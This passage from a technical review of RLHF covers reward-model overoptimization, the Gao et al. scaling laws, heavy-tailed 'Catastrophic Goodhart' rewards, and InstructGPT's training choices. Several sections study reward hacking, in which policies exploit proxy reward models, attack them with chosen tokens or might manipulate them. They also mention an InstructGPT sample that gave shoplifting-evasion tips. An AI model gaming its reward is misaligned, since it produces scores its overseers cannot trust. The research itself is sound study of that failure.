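At first, most of the gain in reward comes from replacing the mediocre second text with the good first one, so quality rises too. Once the second text has almost disappeared, the reward can only rise further if the policy writes the third. The reward function stays the same throughout, and only the texts it scores change.

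*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error "decision-dependent" because optimization changes where the reward model must extrapolate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model must be reliable both on existing labels and in the regions that optimization will move toward. The spurious features can be mundane. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

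### Measuring the curve with a simulated judge

Each point on the 2020 curve required many human comparisons, so repeating the experiment for different reward models was too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. The researchers treated this model's scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

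The gold score first rose and then fell, as human preference had done in 2020. Gao and colleagues fitted it with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. Each method has its own values of a and b, which depend on the proxy's size and training data.

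Setting the slope to zero gives the best distance. For best-of-N, this is d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the formula gives zero gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

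Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong, using a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the simplest, the proxy equals true quality plus unrelated noise. Selecting high scores then selects partly for high noise, so quality rises less than the score does. If quality and noise are both normally distributed and noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in the scores, each extra point of proxy reward brings an average of only 0.75 points of quality. But quality still rises, so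 this kind of noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that no longer resemble the training data, such as the gymnastics summary. For these responses, the link between score and quality weakens or breaks.

A proxy can also reward a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, the proxy may reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their experiments. Finally, a policy could manipulate the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

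### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the 2022 study, Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty by training policies with several penalty strengths and plotting the gold score against the KL divergence. The runs all followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a policy stop earlier on the curve but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

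In this setting, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early. At the right strength, it could prevent overoptimization, but it didn't steer the policy toward better responses during training. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

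If the finding also holds for the 2020 models, the choice of β mattered mostly because it determined where each policy stopped. The reward model can't identify the right stopping point because its score keeps rising past it, so Stiennon and colleagues found it by asking people to judge the summaries.

The fitted formula also gives a rough argument for labeling in batches, as was done in 2020. If researchers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round helps less. This assumes that a and b stay constant and that distances add up. The later experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* fit this pattern of shrinking gains.

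The simulation's main weakness is that the gold model, which acts as the judge, is a GPT-3-style network like the proxies and may share blind spots with them that people don't have. Gao and colleagues also point out that the setup leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what they want, a difference that was the central problem with the 2019 summarizers.

### Other training methods and limited data

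Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate more than they support one exact equation. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds similar patterns in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished responses.

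Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence a policy may use, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The idea behind it is a selection problem. Suppose the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so no method can use them to do better than picking the best of those 2M, which caps the gain at about σ√(2 log 2M). A KL limit of K also caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower cap applies.

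The useful KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats. For OpenAI's 2020 dataset, log M is about 11, and doubling the data would raise the ceiling by only about 3%.

This doesn't mean that the final 2020 policies, at 14 and 18 nats of KL divergence, had been optimized too far. PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward. The model's draws are also independent, whereas much of what a reward model does is apply what it learned from one text to another. Finally, the formula gives a limit on what is achievable, so it levels off where the measured curves fall.

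To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fit better than alternatives in which the gain grew linearly with M or with its square root. It held for best-of-N and for policies reweighted by the reward, with and without noise in the labels. As in 2022, no people judged the responses.

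### Rare texts with enormous rewards

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty can at least stop a policy before further optimization makes its outputs worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some conditions even keeping the KL divergence small gives no protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

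They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The important property of the error is its tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a huge average reward by very occasionally writing a text with an extremely high score and otherwise behaving like the initial model.

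In each row of the illustrative table, the policy writes one kind of high-scoring text just often enough to add 10 to its average reward.

| Tail of the reward | Score of the text | Initial probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| Light | 1,000 | e^(−1000) | 1 in 100 | 9.9 |

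With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less KL divergence as the texts become more extreme, and true quality need not improve at all. The gain still requires a large divergence when the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

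The overoptimized summarizer of 2020 had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its initial model and usually wrote bad summaries. By contrast, the policies in the proof stay close to the initial model and very rarely produce bad outputs, so neither their KL divergence nor a small sample of their texts would reveal the problem.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.026,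 but its numbers give 0.019.) Such a small gain for so much divergence is evidence against the danger in this particular model.

They also note that the proof shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them, and that a reward with an upper limit would rule them out. The reassuring theorem, however, requires errors that are unrelated to quality, which they think is probably false in practice. They suspect that holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, would also lead to little real improvement if the errors were heavy-tailed. Once a few responses receive enormous rewards, the policy loses almost no reward if the quality of the others falls.

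One reply is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that KL divergence can fail and recommend Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to texts whose probability has increased enormously. For order 2, it is

$$D_2(\pi,\rho) = \log \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\rho(y|x)}$$

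In both heavy-tailed rows of the table, this divergence is about 4.6 nats, so moving to rarer and more extreme texts no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite. They also show that the reward from best-of-N grows only as a power of log N.

In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than a KL penalty and brought proxy and gold rewards closer together. They created the extreme rewards deliberately by distorting the scores or attacking the reward model with chosen tokens. This tests the remedy fairly but doesn't show that ordinary reward models need it. Limiting extreme scores also wouldn't correct a moderate, widespread error, such as rm3's high scores for summaries with stubborn landlords and pleas for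 help.

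## What InstructGPT kept and what it changed

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the loop from the two earlier studies to instructions of almost any kind. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Customers asked for stories, lists of ideas, answers and rewritten text, and only about 4% of the prompts asked for a summary. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also contained examples of following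 instructions.

Four of the nine people who wrote the 2020 study also worked on InstructGPT, and much of InstructGPT's method came from that study. The table compares the main choices in the three projects.

| | 2019 | 2020 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the comparison | Best of four | Better of two, with a 9-point confidence scale | Ranking of four to nine |
| Timing of labeling | One-time and live | Batched | Batched |
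| Recruitment of labelers | Freelancers through Scale AI | About 80 contractors through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, kept on if they agreed with researchers | About 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, chosen with a screening test |
| Starting point of the policy | Main models: pretrained GPT-2, with extra training on books for the style tasks | Supervised baseline | GPT-3 fine-tuned on labelers' demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text |
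| Starting point of the reward model | Same as the policy | Same as the policy | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets |
| Size of the reward model | 774 million, same as the policy | 1.3 or 6.7 billion, same as the policy | 6 billion for every policy |
| Loss | Softmax over four scores | Two-way loss on each pair | Two-way loss averaged over all pairs from a prompt |
| Score normalization | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial model's texts | Reference summaries average 0 | Labelers' demonstrations average 0 |
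| KL coefficient β | Adaptive for style tasks; 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate, started from the reward model | Separate, 6 billion, started from the reward model |
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |

The InstructGPT paper gives two conflicting accounts of the reward model's starting point. The main text names the supervised model, but the appendix says the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". The appendix is more specific, so it is probably right about the final version. The choice seems to have mattered little, because Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model.

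### Book summaries in 2021

Between the Reddit summaries and InstructGPT, OpenAI used the loop to summarize whole novels. A novel is too long for GPT-3 to read at once, and a labeler who had to read one before each judgment would produce very few labels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) therefore split each book into short sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of typically 10 to 13 of these summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Labelers could judge each step without having read the book. The group estimated that collecting data on whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

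In 2021, Wu and colleagues mostly followed the 2020 procedure, including its two-way comparisons, but they trained the supervised model on summaries written by labelers instead of Reddit users. InstructGPT later also used labelers' demonstrations, but its labelers ranked more than two outputs at a time instead of comparing pairs.

The group repeated the cycle of labeling and training many times, comparing outputs of the current best policy and training on all the data collected so far. New rounds also changed the inputs, because the model's summaries of sections became the text for the next level. The group therefore trained first on the opening sections of books, then on the first group of sections with its combined summary, and finally on all levels. They didn't systematically measure the effect of the changing inputs, but they generally found that more training on the lowest level improved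 ratings one level up.

The final summaries were much better than those of a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations. They matched human-written summaries for about 5% of books, but often left out important details. The comparison with the imitation model is useful because the 2020 study had no supervised model trained on labelers' own summaries.

In a second comparison of this kind, labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. But the amounts of labeling differed. The supervised model trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model trained on rankings for about 33,000, each with at least four responses. The result shows that adding comparisons to demonstrations helped, but it doesn't show that labelers' time is better spent comparing responses than writing demonstrations.

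### Comparisons, batches and screened labelers

The reward model for InstructGPT learned only from comparisons, as in both earlier studies. Labelers also rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used the ratings and answers to evaluate the models. They did not report testing a reward model trained on the ratings, so the preference for comparisons carried over from the earlier work.

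The InstructGPT team also kept batched labeling. Most comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, and some included outputs of PPO policies. The team noted that labeling and training could be repeated indefinitely but didn't test how much the later comparisons helped. Later work, such as the 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, provides better evidence for collecting fresh comparisons.

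The hiring process changed because the prompts could now involve sensitive subjects. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to difficult prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments on the first two tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third, though these cutoffs weren't strict. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could judge text well. As in 2020, they trained the labelers and answered their questions in a chat room.

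The group hired a second set of labelers to evaluate the finished models. These labelers hadn't taken the screening test or supplied any training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. The 2019 study had no such check. The new labelers came from the same hiring companies as the original ones, so they weren't a sample of the public. The group also didn't compare screened with unscreened labelers as sources of training data.

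A test of the reward model gave a similar result. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The reward model had therefore learned mostly the preferences that labelers shared.

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3%. Screening therefore didn't raise agreement, though it was meant mainly to find people who would notice sensitive content.

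Labelers also had to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluations they had to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers considered more important. The training data therefore did little to teach the reward model to favor refusals. In one published sample, InstructGPT answers a question about shoplifting with several suggestions for avoiding detection. The researchers left refusal training for later work.

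### Choosing the KL coefficient

InstructGPT kept PPO, the separate value network that the 2020 study had tested, a reward model that stayed fixed during each run, and a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised starting point. OpenAI compared PPO with supervised training but not with another reinforcement learning algorithm.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested different values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. People rated the resulting models poorly when β was 0 and when it was 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This is direct evidence that a moderate penalty helped, and that the policies' additional training on ordinary pretraining text did not replace it.

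InstructGPT's final penalty coefficient, 0.02, is lower than the 0.05 used in 2020, but this doesn't necessarily make the total penalty smaller. The penalty adds up the log ratios for all the tokens, and InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens, while the Reddit summarizer could write up to 48. If the average log ratio is 0.3 nats per token, a 48-token summary has a penalty of 0.05 × 48 × 0.3 = 0.72, while a 200-token response has a penalty of 0.02 × 200 × 0.3 = 1.2.

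The 2019 values also cannot be compared directly with the later ones, because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores, while the 2020 work and InstructGPT only shifted theirs.

### Ranking several responses

Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Like picking the best of four in 2019, this saved reading time, but a ranking gives more information. Ranking four responses shows which one the labeler preferred in all six pairs, while picking the best shows this only for the three pairs that include the winner. Ranking nine responses covers 36 pairs. Without ties, the 33,207 training prompts would have produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

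When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together and trained on each pair separately, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times during that pass.

The solution was to use all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. If K is the number of responses, the loss for a prompt is

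$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair, y_w is the response the labeler ranked higher, and y_l is the other one. The number before the sum is one divided by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Suppose the reward model scores four responses at 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the labeler ranks them in the same order. Of the six pairs, three differ by 0.5 and have a loss of 0.47 each, two differ by 1 and have a loss of 0.31 each, and one differs by 1.5 and has a loss of 0.20. The average loss is 0.38. If the labeler swaps the last two responses, the average rises to 0.46. The 2019 loss would be 0.79 in both cases, because it used only the labeler's top choice.

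Combining the pairs also saves computation. The reward model scores each of nine responses once, and those nine scores cover all 36 comparisons. Processing each pair separately would require scoring 72 responses.

Ouyang and colleagues report that training on the pairs from each ranking together stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they give no figures. They chose rankings to collect data faster, and didn't test whether rankings lead to better policies than the same number of hours spent on two-way comparisons.

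### A smaller reward model

In the earlier studies, the reward model was as large as the policy. InstructGPT used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of all three sizes, so the largest policy was about 29 times as large as the reward model.

A reward model with 175 billion parameters could predict held-out comparisons slightly better, but its training was less stable, which was a particular problem because the value network started as a copy of it. Larger reward and value networks would also have needed much more computing. With 6 billion parameters each, alongside a 175-billion-parameter policy and an unchanged copy of the policy for the KL penalty, the total was 362 billion parameters. With all four networks at the largest size, it would have been 700 billion.

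In preliminary experiments, reward models with 6 billion parameters trained reliably at many learning rates and produced policies as strong as those trained with larger reward models. The researchers don't report these results in detail. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of the policy's own size.

A small reward model could still miss errors that a large policy learns to make. The results were equal for the amount of training in these experiments, but that doesn't show that a 6-billion-parameter reward model would be good enough for much longer runs.

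### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

The first InstructGPT policies followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", because it could give people a reason to use the original model. To reduce it, they trained the policy on ordinary pretraining text at the same time as on the reward. The full objective is

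$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first part of the objective is the reward with its KL penalty. The second part is higher when the policy gives more probability to passages from GPT-3's training data. For every customer prompt in reinforcement learning, the program used eight passages of pretraining text. It computed the gradient for each part, multiplied the pretraining gradient by the weight γ, which was 27.8, and added the two before updating the policy. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained this way, which the paper calls PPO-ptx.

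The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag requires picking the most plausible continuation of a passage. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
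| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text reversed most of the declines in these tests. It helped less in tests without worked examples, where the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with PPO alone and rose only to 15.2 with pretraining text added.

The researchers also tried to solve the problem with a stronger KL penalty. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without pretraining text and raised β as high as 2, 100 times the usual value. They measured the divergence from the original GPT-3, so the penalty pulled the policy toward the model whose abilities they wanted to keep. SQuADv2 and DROP scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably. Measuring the divergence from the supervised model gave similar results.

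A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the responses the policy writes to customers' prompts. The policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those responses and still change on texts that resemble a reading test. Pretraining text covers a much wider range, and training on it also penalizes the policy for giving low probability to passages people have written, even if the policy would never generate them.

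Some of the damage may also have come from the supervised stage. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuADv2 with worked examples, the supervised model of that size scored 46.6, and PPO alone scored 48.1. A penalty for diverging from the supervised model would do little to restore an ability that model had already lost. The comparison is rough because the supervised model in the evaluations made 16 passes through the demonstrations, while PPO started from a different version that had made two.

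The experiments support mixing in pretraining text and the approximate weight, γ, given to it. On the smallest model, a γ of 20 or more could reverse the declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher values reduced the reward, but labelers rated policies trained with and without the pretraining text about equally. The exception was on prompts written for the original GPT-3, where the larger policies did slightly worse with it.

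The extra text also doubled the training time at the ratio the group chose. It undid some of the improvement from PPO on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative when the prompt included sample questions and answers.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
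| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

This fits the purpose of the extra text, which is to keep the policy closer to its original training data. That data presumably contains many of the misconceptions, along with the knowledge that helps on reading tests.

### Shorter runs

InstructGPT used 256,000 episodes, about a quarter as many as the 2020 study and an eighth as many as the 2019 study. These covered about 31,000 different prompts, so each one came up about eight times. PPO made one pass over each batch of responses, while the earlier studies made four.

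The researchers tested longer training on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretraining text. Training for more than 256,000 episodes didn't help. In three runs of 512,000 episodes, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. This supports a short run for the smallest model, but they left open whether more prompts or a larger policy would change the result.

Training even the largest policy took little computation compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while training the 175-billion-parameter policy with PPO and pretraining text used 60, less than 2% as much. These figures don't include the labelers' work.

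### What OpenAI left behind

By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had dropped three features of the 2019 experiments. One was live labeling, which it had replaced with batch labeling in 2020. It didn't test whether live labels would have improved InstructGPT's results.

By 2020, OpenAI had also dropped the controller that adjusted β during a run. A fixed coefficient is simpler. The researchers used tests for InstructGPT to help choose a good value, but they didn't compare a fixed coefficient with an adaptive one.

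Finally, the policy started from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, no longer directly from a pretrained model. For InstructGPT, the researchers tried starting points with one or two passes through the demonstrations and with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. The versions with 10% stood out somewhat, but they concluded that PPO was not very sensitive to the choice. They didn't test starting points without demonstrations, so the results don't show how well PPO would have worked from plain GPT-3.

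The supervised stage still had a practical purpose. GPT-3 often treated an instruction as a document to continue. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. The researchers chose the prompt as an illustration, but they didn't select the output. Labelers' comparisons are of little use if none of the responses attempts the task, and a policy that rarely attempts it gives PPO little good behavior to reinforce.

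### PPO in 2025 and 2026

PPO with a learned reward model and a value network is still in use, but it is no longer the single standard method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three alternatives that train on human preferences without a separately learned reward: DPO, which learns from pairs of responses; IPO, which also learns from pairs but doesn't assume that a reward explains the preferences; and KTO, which needs only a judgment of whether a single response is desirable. For tasks with checkable answers, methods such as GRPO and DAPO replace the value network with the average score of a group of answers, and often replace the reward model with an answer checker. Learned reward models remain useful where no program can judge the result, and the Google DeepMind experiments of 2026 still trained one from comparisons. Researchers also still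 ran PPO on the Reddit summarization task in 2025, as a baseline for newer methods.
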